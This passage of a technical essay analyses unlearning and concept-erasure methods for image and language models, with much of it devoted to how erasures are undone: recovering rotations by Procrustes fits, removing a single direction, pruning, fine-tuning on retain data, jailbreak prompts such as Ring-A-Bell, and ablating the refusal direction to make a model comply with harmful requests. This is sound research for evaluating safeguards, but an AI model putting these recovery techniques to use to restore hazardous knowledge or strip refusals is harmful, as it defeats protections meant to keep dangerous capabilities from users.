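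The method replaces W with PW, where P is orthogonal, but does not rotate the queries, which are the readouts here. In a layer with a single attention head, rotating the queries by P as well would restore every dot product. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses the same identity to run a language model on rotated activations without changing its attention scores.

Sun and colleagues motivate the method with a small experiment on the prompt "cat". They changed the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in three ways:

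- Multiplying all the weights by 0.5 had a negligible effect on the cat.
- Rotating each column of the matrix separately badly damaged the images.
- Rotating the whole matrix slightly by one shared Q changed the cat into something else while the image stayed coherent.

They conclude that concepts depend mainly on the directions of the columns, and image quality on the angles between them. One word and some sample pictures are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The third result also doesn't show that a rotation can be selective, since an arbitrary shared rotation would affect other words too.

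Selectivity has to come from the choice of P. The developer picks an *anchor* for each target, a related concept to put in its place, such as "dog" for "cat" or "sky" for "airplane". Let the columns of C₁ be embeddings of the targets, those of C\* the anchors, and those of C₀ the concepts to keep. The basic version of the method minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

over all orthogonal P. The first term pulls targets towards their anchors, and the second holds the retained concepts still.

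This is an *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, which asks for the orthogonal matrix that best carries one set of vectors onto another, and it has an exact solution. Put the starting vectors side by side in a matrix X = [WC₁, WC₀] and their destinations in Y = [WC\*, WC₀]. Expanding the square gives

‖PX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(PᵀYXᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on P, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals the sum of the entries of Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀPᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the best choice makes that matrix the identity, which gives P = UVᵀ. No training is necessary.

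P must preserve lengths and dot products, which limits how much it disrupts the representation but also limits what it can do to the targets. If P leaves a retained vector r unchanged, then (Pa) · r = (Pa) · (Pr) = a · r for any target a. P can therefore move a target onto its anchor while leaving every retained vector unchanged only if the anchor has the same length as the target and the same dot product with each retained vector. In practice these conditions are never met exactly, so the solution is a compromise between moving the targets and disturbing the retained vectors.

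The conflicts grow with the number of targets, so the final method replaces the first term, which sends each target to a particular anchor. The new term pushes the space spanned by the targets away from any part of itself that the anchors do not share. The developer controls the strength of the edit with separate weights for erasing, preserving concepts in general and preserving close neighbours, rather than with an angle.

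To test the method, Sun and colleagues made ten edited copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, each with a different object class erased, and had an image classifier label 200 pictures for each prompt. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 98.6% of pictures before the edit and 2.7% after it. Its accuracy for the nine other classes was about 98.6% both before and after. In a harder test, they erased 100 celebrities at once, which took 4.3 seconds. A face detector's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 3.4% for the erased celebrities, and from 97.5% to 94.4% for 100 others.

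They also attacked the edited model with prompts designed to get around the erasure of nudity. The success rate of one set of these prompts, Ring-A-Bell, fell from 98% to 5%. But on FLUX.1, a newer image model without separate cross-attention layers, it fell only from 93% to 43%, so users could evidently still reach the concept through prompts alone.

### Rotation Control Unlearning

In language models, the closest equivalent is a method that learns the rotation by gradient descent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction to it. Ordinary LoRA adds the correction, giving W + BA. Zhang and colleagues multiply instead:

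W → (I + BA)W.

To make I + BA close to a rotation, they penalise ‖(BA)ᵀ + BA‖², which is zero when BA is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that its transpose is its negative. The matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix C, exp(C) = I + C + C²/2 + ..., is exactly a rotation. When C is small, the terms after I + C are negligible, so I + C is nearly a rotation.

If C is skew-symmetric, I + C is not exactly a rotation unless C is zero. In a plane, let C send (1, 0) to (0, t) and (0, 1) to (−t, 0). Then I + C turns vectors by the angle whose tangent is t and stretches them by a factor of √(1 + t²). For t = 0.1, this is a turn of 5.7 degrees and a stretch of 0.5%. No value of t gives a turn of 90 degrees, so one such update can't change a readout the way the pure rotation in the toy example did. If C is exactly skew-symmetric, I + C always has an inverse, because it never shortens a vector.

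The training data pairs questions from the forget set with random labels or answers such as "I don't know". Ordinary training on these pairs therefore determines what the update does, and the rotation constrains its form. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to forget biology, physics, chemistry, economics and earth science, one after another. An additional penalty kept each update from overlapping with the previous one. The table shows accuracy after the fifth subject, including results for two versions of the method with a component removed.

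| Version | Questions used for forgetting | Other questions on the forgotten subject | Related material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8% | 98.3% | about 91% |
| Full method | 1.0% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA form, other parts unchanged | 2.5% | 31.9% | 90.0% |
| No skew-symmetry penalty | 99.8% | 98.0% | 88.0% |

These are multiple-choice questions, so a model that had simply lost the knowledge would still guess some correctly. A score of 1% suggests the model had learned to avoid the right answer or decline to answer.

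The third row is the fairest test of the rotation itself. Multiplying instead of adding made the forgetting generalise better to new questions, but it did not preserve related material any better. Without the penalty (last row), the model forgot nothing, which is odd because the geometry does not explain why an unconstrained update would fail to cause forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues report that the entries of B and A are between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth in size, which is also puzzling. If every entry were that small, a rank-8 update to a matrix 4,096 wide could turn a vector by only about three millionths of a radian, which seems far too little to change a model's answers. The figures may be averages in which positive and negative entries cancel out.

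The method's strength is adjustable through a number β:

W → (I + βBA)W.

Multiplying C by β multiplies every angle of the rotation exp(C) by β. A separate detector chooses β by comparing each prompt with the forget set. For unrelated prompts it sets β to 0, which restores the original weights. The model's score on a test of common sense therefore stayed at exactly 79.19% because of the detector rather than the rotation.

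In practice, forgetting goes from none to complete over a fairly narrow range of β. On the school subjects, β had no effect below about 0.15, and forgetting was complete by 0.45. Because W is frozen, anyone with the files can restore the original model by setting β to 0 for every prompt.

### Rotations that depend on the input

Other methods rotate activations while the model runs, usually to change a tendency rather than to remove knowledge. Some of these methods aren't invertible, even though the change to each individual activation is a rotation.

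*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes two ways to rotate activations within a plane that contains the direction for refusing requests. The first rotates every activation by the same angle, which is a single orthogonal matrix and can be undone by rotating back. The second rotates every activation to a fixed target angle, so the amount of rotation depends on the activation's starting angle.

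In the toy example, the activations for code with and without a hole are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane of the first and third coordinates. Turning both *by* 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still distinct, while turning both *to* 90 degrees gives (0, 1) in each case. The full activation is then (0, c, 1) for every prompt, which removes the verdict as completely as a projection does. Vu and Nguyen treat deletion as a special case of rotation, since deleting a feature and restoring the activation's length is equivalent to turning the activation to 90 degrees from that feature.

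As Vu and Nguyen changed the target angle, most of their six models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Scores on general benchmarks held up well except in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did worse on all of them when the target was between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference from other features that share the plane. They rotated only activations that pointed towards refusal in this experiment. When they rotated all activations, the small models often produced incoherent text.

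Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, use reflections. The Householder matrix

H = I − 2uuᵀ

flips the component of an activation along the unit vector u and leaves the rest alone. (A projection subtracts that component once, and H subtracts it twice.) H is its own inverse. Pham and Nguyen take u from a probe that separates truthful from untruthful answers, reflect only the activations that the probe classifies as untruthful, and then turn each result by an angle that a small network predicts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised Llama 2's accuracy from 29.6% to 51.8%. Reflection alone had almost no effect.

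The reflection is invertible, but the whole procedure may not be, because it leaves activations on the truthful side unchanged and may move an activation from the other side to the same point as one of them. A method called a "rotation" is therefore not necessarily invertible. A fixed orthogonal matrix can always be inverted, but a rule that chooses the angle from the activation has to be checked case by case. Whether or not the edit is invertible, anyone with the weights can skip a run-time rotation, just as they could skip a run-time projection.

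### Does rotation do less damage than deletion?

The argument for rotation is that it preserves whatever the developer wants to keep. Sun and colleagues argue that multiplying a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix preserves the lengths of its columns and the angles between them, whereas adding a correction to the matrix changes both.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because later layers compare rotated vectors with fixed weights rather than with one another, and rotation changes the angles to those weights. Suppose a 90-degree rotation carries a skill's direction v into an empty direction u. If a retained readout w has no component along u, its value for a representation h falls by (v · h)(w · v), exactly as it would if v were deleted. If w does have a component along u, the rotation adds a second disturbance. A smaller angle does less harm but leaves more of the skill's signal in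 place, as does subtracting only part of the component along v.

Because rotation keeps the activation's length, it doesn't change the scale of the other features after normalization. RMSNorm divides each activation by the root mean square of its entries. In the toy example, this turns (1, 0.7, 0) into roughly (1.42, 0.99, 0), so formality is 0.99. After deletion, the activation is (0, 0.7, 0) and formality becomes 1.73, as it would for any positive c, because it is the only nonzero entry. After a 90-degree rotation into the third coordinate, formality is still 0.99. The advantage of rotation should be much smaller in a real activation with thousands of entries, where one direction usually contributes little to the length.

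Preserving a representation's length matters more when the alternative is to add a large vector. Pham and Nguyen measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Their rotation method barely changed it, from 13.71 to 13.72. A popular method that adds a fixed vector raised it to 14.20 at its recommended strength and to 134 at a higher one.

Rotation's benefit for removal looks modest so far. Sun and colleagues compared their rotation method with SPEED, a recent editing method that adds a correction. After each method had erased 100 celebrities, the detector recognised 94.4% of the retained celebrities and 3.4% of the erased ones with rotation, compared with 92.7% and 5.2% with SPEED. UCE, an older additive method, did far worse, at 76.8% and 58.7%. Rotation's small lead over SPEED may not come from rotation itself, because the two methods differ in more than the form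 of the update.

### Undoing a rotation

Anyone who knows Q can undo the edit by multiplying by Qᵀ. In Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the rotation is P, and PᵀPW = W up to rounding error. The developer doesn't have to publish P, and computing it from the formula requires the original W, so an attacker who could compute P would already have the unedited weights. Keeping P secret doesn't help for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the original weights are public. A developer who released only the edited weights would be better protected until someone estimated the rotation.

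An attacker can recover P with the same Procrustes formula that produced it, given pairs of activations in which x is the original and y is the rotated version for the same input. These pairs might come from an earlier release of the model, or from a service that once returned the original activations to its users. The attacker puts the originals in X and the rotated versions in Y, then computes UVᵀ as before.

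Balestriero and LeCun prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) that k pairs are enough to determine a rotation in k dimensions if the activations span the space. For a language model whose activations have 4,096 entries, 4,096 pairs are enough. The model computes one activation per layer for every token (a word or part of a word), so a text of a few thousand words could supply them.

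If the developer rotated only one plane, two pairs of original and rotated vectors are usually enough to recover the rotation. The difference Qh − h lies in the plane of rotation, so two such differences usually determine the plane. The angle between the projections of h and Qh onto that plane is the rotation angle. In the toy example, the plane's two axes and the angle fully specify the rotation.

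These minimums assume exact data. When the two sets are related only roughly by a rotation, using more pairs averages out the error. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting point. Each activation has 512 entries, and McCann collected the activations from 256 passages of 256 tokens each, about 65,000 tokens in all.

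McCann's readout was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break an activation into a few recognisable features and rebuild it from them. In most layers, an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other copies' activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. After a single Procrustes rotation, its reconstructions explained 85–99% of the variance. So a fixed readout can fail completely on activations that contain nearly all the information it uses. Even after the rotation, individual features still fired quite differently across copies, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44.

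An attacker may be able to recover the rotation even without paired samples. Balestriero and LeCun show that the means and covariances of unpaired samples can't identify the rotation if the activations are *whitened*, meaning that they have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Activations in language models usually aren't whitened. If each principal direction has a different variance, an attacker can match the directions by variance and recover the rotation up to the sign of each direction. Even when the activations are whitened, structure beyond the means and covariances can reveal the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun aligned an image encoder with a separately trained text encoder without any matching pairs. On a test with 100 classes, the correct label was then among the top five for 64% of images.

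An attacker with no original activations can ignore Q and train a new readout on labelled examples, as probing and relearning tests do. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report either test. For Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the algebra shows that a probe refitted to the rotated keys would identify the erased concept exactly as well as before. The algebra doesn't determine how much of the concept reaches the layers after the attention step, or how many training examples it would take for the model to generate pictures of the concept again.

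## What does gradient-based unlearning do inside the model?

Gradient-based unlearning adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower a loss, whereas deletion and rotation use a formula for the edited activation. Very different weights can produce the same loss, so researchers have to look inside the trained model to find out whether the capability is gone or only blocked.

### Losses on the output

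Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, training minimises

L = E[log π(x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. Ordinary training minimises −E[log π(x)], so the two differ only in sign.

The sign matters because log π(x) has no lower limit. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When the correct token has probability p, a step of gradient ascent lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001, so the score falls fastest when the model has already stopped predicting the token. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can make the whole model collapse. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds a retain loss.

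*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) instead weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the current probability of a text with the original model's, π₀(x). With r = π(x)/π₀(x), its loss is

L = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)],

where β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as r does, and the push on each text is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent. Training starts at r = 1, where the two methods push equally hard. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made each token of a 100-token passage ten times less likely. Then r is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, r^β is 10⁻¹⁰, and the push has almost vanished.

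Neither loss refers to activations, so a model could satisfy them by losing a fact, or by keeping it and lowering the answer's score in the last layer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) tried several output losses on hazardous facts in Llama-3.1-8B. The best one directly lowered the score of the correct token. The model then rarely produced the harmful answers, but it could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on intermediate activations prevented it from either producing or recognising them.

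Output losses also affect more than their target. The update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation entering it and the gradient from the output, so two sentences with similar activations and gradients produce similar updates. Sondej and Yang measured this in Llama-3.2-1B with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Unlearning that sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by the cosine between the two updates. The figure was 54% for the German translation of the Paris sentence, 16% for the Russian one, and around 8% for more distant facts. Much of the update therefore acts on what sentences about capitals have in common rather than on the link between France and Paris.

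Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that gradient ascent and other unlearning losses moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B mainly along the few directions in which activations for the forget set varied most. In their simplified mathematical model, the mean squared movement along a direction is proportional to the variance along it, so activations move about ten times as far along a direction with 100 times the variance. Further training most easily reverses the movement along these high-variance directions.

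### Losses on activations

Other methods apply the forget loss to activations in the middle of the network. Let h be the activation of the model being trained, and h₀ the original model's activation for the same text. The table gives the forget loss of four such methods for a single activation. Each normally adds a retain loss that keeps h close to h₀ on the retain set.

| Method | Forget loss | What satisfies it |
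|---|---|---|
| RMU | ‖h − cu‖² | The same vector cu for every forget text |
| Circuit Breakers | ReLU(cos(h, h₀)) | Any h at least 90° from h₀ |
| MLP Breaking | ReLU(h · h₀), divided by the average ‖h₀‖² | Any h at least 90° from h₀, or a very short h |
| LUNAR | ‖h − (h₀ + r)‖ | The original activation plus a fixed vector r |

In RMU, u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and c is a large constant. If the loss reached zero, every forget text would have the same activation at that layer. No readout of that activation could distinguish one hazardous question from another, so RMU would have removed more than a projection does. But the loss doesn't reach zero in training, so what remains in the activation has to be measured.

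Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced Circuit Breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to stop harmful responses in general rather than remove one body of knowledge. They also tried a random target like RMU's, but it needed a lot of tuning, and they concluded that a random vector was "neither necessary nor optimal". Circuit Breakers cut Mistral-7B's compliance rate from 76.7% to 9.8%, averaged over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, while its score on a set of general benchmarks stayed at 65.4%.

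### Turning a vector or burying it

Training can lower the cosine between the original and new activations in two different ways. It can rotate the activation by 90 degrees, or keep it and add a long vector in an unrelated direction. The table compares these changes for the toy insecure-code activation h₀ = (1, 0.7, 0), which has length 1.22. It lists the dot product of the original and new activations divided by ‖h₀‖², and the last column shows the skill's readout after RMSNorm has rescaled the activation.

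| Change | Activation | Cosine with h₀ | Scaled dot product | Skill readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.7, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Turn 90° into the third coordinate | (0, 0, 1.22) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a vector 3 times as long | (1, 0.7, 3.66) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Add a vector 10 times as long | (1, 0.7, 12.2) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Shrink to a tenth | (0.1, 0.07, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.42 |

Adding a vector ten times as long as the activation lowers the cosine to 0.10, the same as an 84-degree rotation would. But the first two coordinates stay the same, and subtracting the added vector would restore the activation exactly. The model's behaviour still changes, because RMSNorm divides every entry by the new, larger length, which shrinks the skill's signal to a tenth of its original size. A readout with weights ten times as large would make up for this.

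Sondej and Yang observed that cosine-based losses tend to lengthen activations, which suggests that training does lower the cosine by adding unrelated vectors. They replaced the cosine with a dot product, which adding an unrelated vector can't reduce. For the same amount of unlearning, the dot product did much less damage to the rest of the model.

Shrinking the activation can lower the dot product, as the last row of the table shows, but RMSNorm would undo the shrinking. MLP Breaking largely avoids this problem by applying its loss to the output of the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes one position at a time. Researchers think that MLPs store most of the model's factual knowledge. The loss applies before the model adds this output to the residual stream, so shrinking the output reduces only the MLP's contribution. In Sondej and Yang's tests, applying the loss there instead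 of to the residual stream improved the trade-off between unlearning and damage by 40%.

Fang and colleagues use a loss that pushes activations away from their original positions, with a second term to stop them from going too far. To limit the damage, they project the weight updates rather than the activations. If x is a retained activation entering a weight matrix and Δw is the update, the matrix's output for x stays the same whenever xΔw = 0. The method removes most of the part of the update that violates this condition, but leaves some because forgotten and retained knowledge overlap. It reduced general performance by 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. The projection protects the retain set, but it doesn't guarantee that any information has been removed from the forget set's activations.

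### LUNAR's one direction

Models that have gone through gradient ascent or RMU often produce wrong answers or gibberish on the forgotten topic. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) wanted them to decline politely instead. They collected reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. The vector r is the average activation on these prompts minus the average on the forget set. Adding r moves a forget-set activation towards the region where the model says it can't answer. *TULIP* (2026) gives a slightly more general loss, with target h₀ + cr, where c sets how far the activation moves.

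One test question asked for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model gave a wrong date. After LUNAR, it replied that it could not determine the date. A model retrained without the contract also made up a date. LUNAR's reply may be preferable, but it differs from the retrained model's answer, which unlearning usually aims to match.

LUNAR trains only the last matrix of one MLP, and its loss has an exact solution that reveals what training adds. Let each row of H be an input to this matrix for one token, and let W₀ be the original matrix. Let m be a column with a 1 for every forget-set token and a 0 for every retain-set token. The desired outputs are then HW₀ + mrᵀ. Apart from a small stabilising term, the least-squares solution of Shen and colleagues is

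W = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(HW₀ + mrᵀ) = W₀ + grᵀ, where g = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀm.

LUNAR's change to the matrix, grᵀ, has rank one. For an input x, the new output is the old output plus (x · g) times r. The number x · g is the output of a linear detector fitted to give 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retained ones. So LUNAR keeps the matrix's original output and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by a detector for the forgotten topic.

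Measurements on Llama-2-7B agree with this algebra. After the model unlearned a set of synthetic contracts with LUNAR, the weight change was nearly rank one. The model answered about 5% of questions about the contracts correctly on a single try, and about 30% at least once in 16 tries. Removing the main direction of the weight change raised single-try accuracy to 100%. Removing a direction estimated without the original weights raised it to 45%.

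Shen and colleagues had reported that LUNAR was robust to attackers with access to the weights, but evidently this applied only to the attacks they tried. The contracts were synthetic facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, so the figures might be lower for knowledge from pretraining. An edit spread over several layers might also be harder to remove.

### What remains in RMU models

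RMU's target doesn't contain the original activation, so we have no similar algebraic reason to expect the knowledge to survive. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In 2024, researchers examined a version of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, its activations suddenly became much longer at the layer where the loss applied, and pointed in a very different direction from the original model's. Much of the change was a single large vector for each subject, so the researchers projected those vectors out.

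The model then mostly wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of the score it had lost on the WMDP biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. The recovered knowledge must have stayed in the weights, because a projection can't add knowledge.

The other 29% and 55% are harder to interpret. RMU trains the matrices that produce the MLPs' outputs, so neurons that once contributed something useful on hazardous topics may now contribute to the large vector instead. In that case, some knowledge is gone. A preliminary check was inconclusive. But projecting out one average vector per subject also leaves behind any disturbance that varies from prompt to prompt, so 71% and 45% are best read as minimum estimates of what survived.

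A follow-up in 2026 applied the same kind of test to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. The methods included ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU designed to withstand later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

| Method | Share of the loss recovered | Score after unlearning | Score after removing a direction |
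|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

There was no confirmed recovery for the other two methods, gradient difference and a variant of NPO. Removing random directions produced no significant recovery in any model, and general knowledge scores stayed about the same.

Multiple-choice scores need checking against what the model writes. Removing one direction from the NPO model more than doubled its score, even though the model produced incoherent text on every topic. Even for the two RMU models, only 40–47% of a small sample of newly correct answers came with an explanation that supported them. The benchmark probably overstates how much usable knowledge came back. However, damage to the models accounts for some of the unsupported answers, because only 60–63% of the answers that had been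 right all along had a supporting explanation.

The follow-up also tested whether ordinary refusal was hiding the knowledge. Removing the refusal direction from the ILU-RMU model lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but didn't raise its biology score, so refusal and unlearning were separate mechanisms in that model.

### A vector that works in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) ruled out, for their experiment, the possibility that a direction computed from the forget set carries some of the forgotten information back into the model. They fine-tuned models on facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each, and then made the models forget 1% of the authors. Their main method trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the score on the forgotten English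 questions from 93 to about 3.

They then trained a separate copy of the model to forget a different group of authors, and measured how its activations changed on English questions about authors whom the first copy still remembered. This gave one vector per layer, computed without the questions the first copy had been trained to forget, so the vectors could not have contained the forgotten answers. When the researchers subtracted them from the first copy's activations at three consecutive layers, over half of its lost English performance returned. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 90% returned. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect.

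The same English vectors also recovered part of the forgotten knowledge in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on training the model to say "I don't know".

Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the vectors by testing on the forgotten questions, so 50% and 90% are the most this approach could recover rather than what an outsider would typically get. The forget set also covered only two authors, and unlearning thousands of facts might change the model more deeply.

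In the early and middle layers, the model's activations for questions in different languages were about equally well aligned before and after unlearning. Differences appeared mainly in the later layers. That would fit late blocking, where the model still retrieves the fact but then fails to express it. But as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving anything. For Chinese questions, the activations of the original and unlearned models were also already clearly separated by layer 10.

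A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning them in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. This is hard to explain if unlearning acts only on the wording of the output, so the suppression must act at least partly on something the two languages share.

### Adding a direction or ablating it

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, compared two training targets on the same models, with one based on addition and the other on something close to deletion. Both use a unit vector v for a concept such as truthfulness, which they found with a linear probe. On the forget set, *representational addition* trains h towards

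h₀ + cv,

and *representational ablation* trains it towards

h₀ − c(v · h₀)v.

With c = 1, the second target is the ordinary projection, and with c = 2 it is the Householder reflection. But in their main experiments on ablation, Dang and colleagues used values of c between 11 and 120, and much larger ones in some further tests. With c = 50, the target reverses the component along v and makes it 49 times as large instead of deleting it, so dividing by −49 would restore the original component.

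So in practice, both methods add a large vector along v, and in ablation its size and sign depend on the input. This would explain why "ablating" truthfulness reduced knowledge of biology. Truthfulness and biology have no obvious connection, so deleting only truthfulness should have had little effect on a biology test.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the biology column gives the WMDP score. The last two columns give the biology score after researchers removed the main direction of the change and after they pruned the weights most responsible for forgetting.

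| Training target | MMLU | Biology | Direction removed | Weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4% | 63.9% | | |
| Add a random vector | 55.9% | 26.8% | 62.8% | 57.2% |
| Add truthfulness | 54.9% | 29.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| Add refusal | 51.7% | 26.2% | 62.5% | 47.6% |
| Ablate a random vector | 57.7% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 53.7% |
| Ablate truthfulness | 52.0% | 39.8% | 54.4% | 54.0% |
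| Ablate refusal | 54.2% | 48.3% | 60.6% | 53.6% |

Addition was better at unlearning than ablation. With the truthfulness vector, it lowered the biology score further and preserved more general knowledge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Dang and colleagues tuned each method separately and gave the retain loss a weight of 1,200 for addition and 20 for ablation.

Removing one direction undid 96–97% of the loss in the addition models, compared with 71% for RMU on the same base model. The training targets may explain the gap. Addition trains activations toward their original value plus a vector, so removing the vector should leave the original, whereas RMU trains them toward the vector alone. The two experiments also differed in other ways that could have contributed to the gap.

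Of the models in the table, the truthfulness-ablated one had the lowest biology score after this step, at 54.4%. I don't take this as evidence that ablation removes knowledge more thoroughly. If the training had worked exactly as intended, removing v would restore the original activation except for its truthfulness component. The remaining drop in biology score could be a side effect of training with a weaker retain loss, which would also fit the lower MMLU score.

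Comparing the three approaches properly would require applying a true projection, a rotation and a gradient-based method to the same model, with the same forget set and recovery tests. Dang and colleagues compare two gradient-based methods, neither of which deletes a direction.

### A learned switch

Another experiment by Dang and colleagues helps separate the effect of the vector from that of the training. When they drew a new random vector at every training step, the average WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, and the activations kept a cosine of 0.98 with the originals. Random vectors in different directions largely cancel out, so the best response to a changing target is to keep the activations near h₀. With a fixed vector, the score fell to 26.5% and the cosine to 0.11, which is what adding a perpendicular vector about nine times as long as the original activation would produce.

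The other experiment added the concept vector to the activations while the model ran, without any training. This changed how truthful the answers were but didn't make the model forget selectively. As the vector grew, the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Training must therefore supply the selectivity, by teaching the network to produce the vector only on forget-set text. LUNAR's detector g does this explicitly in one matrix.

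The switch isn't very precise, because it also turns on for prompts outside the forget set. When Dang and colleagues used a refusal vector on Llama-3-8B, the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%. With a vector for "give the capital of this country", Zephyr-7B's accuracy at naming capitals from a bare prompt rose from 24.6% to 69.0%. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which may be too unlike short instructions to teach the network not to add the vector when it processes them.

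A model that unlearns biology and cybersecurity together also seems to suppress both through a shared direction. In the model trained with a random vector, removing a direction computed from biology data raised the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 41.2%, close to the original 43.3%.

Someone who could only write prompts would recover much less. Adversarial text at the start of the prompt raised the random-vector model's biology score from 26.8% to only 30.1%, although the model trained with the refusal vector reached 41.4%. Optimising that text required access to the weights, so an ordinary user would probably do worse.

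### Pruning and quantisation

*Pruning*, which sets selected weights to zero, raised the random-vector model's biology score to 57.2%, about 82% of the way back to the original. Removing weights should not restore knowledge if unlearning had erased it by changing the weights that store it. The pruned weights had a strong influence on forgetting and little on general text, so they probably belonged to the mechanism that blocked the knowledge. Dang and colleagues tried 25 settings and reported the one with the highest WMDP score, so the result is an optimistic figure for an attacker. Pruning lowered the score of the model with a random ablation, which had little to recover, from 60.5% to 53.7%.

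*Quantisation*, which rounds weights to save memory, could accidentally reverse unlearning. Suppose the rounded weights must be multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the edit disappears. Methods that spread many tiny changes across the network should be most at risk, and a strong retain loss encourages tiny changes.

Shen and colleagues report that quantisation doesn't affect LUNAR, whether someone quantises the model to save memory or as an attack. This is plausible because LUNAR concentrates its whole change in one matrix. But that concentration also made the change easy to undo, since removing a single direction restored every forgotten answer.

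## How much fine-tuning brings the capability back?

A relearning test shows different things depending on the fine-tuning text. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 facts about viruses. If it answers questions about them correctly after fine-tuning on the same 100 facts, it may have learned them again. But if the tester trains it on only 80 of the facts and it also gets the other 20 right, the training text can't have supplied those 20 answers, provided that the 80 facts don't imply them. If fine-tuning on general biology articles restores the facts, an attacker doesn't need hazardous material to recover them.

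In 2024, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on small samples of text, some hazardous and some harmless. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Fine-tuning data | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% |
| 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% |

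Both models recovered completely after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples from the retain set. The retain set left out the hazardous topics, so ten samples from it could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### Training on some facts and scoring others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, the model would have read different text in training and ended up with different weights. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, if U(θ) stands for the unlearned weights and Y for the answer,

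I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Nobody can retrain a large model for every possible answer, so they estimate this quantity with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the model on T, then score it on V.

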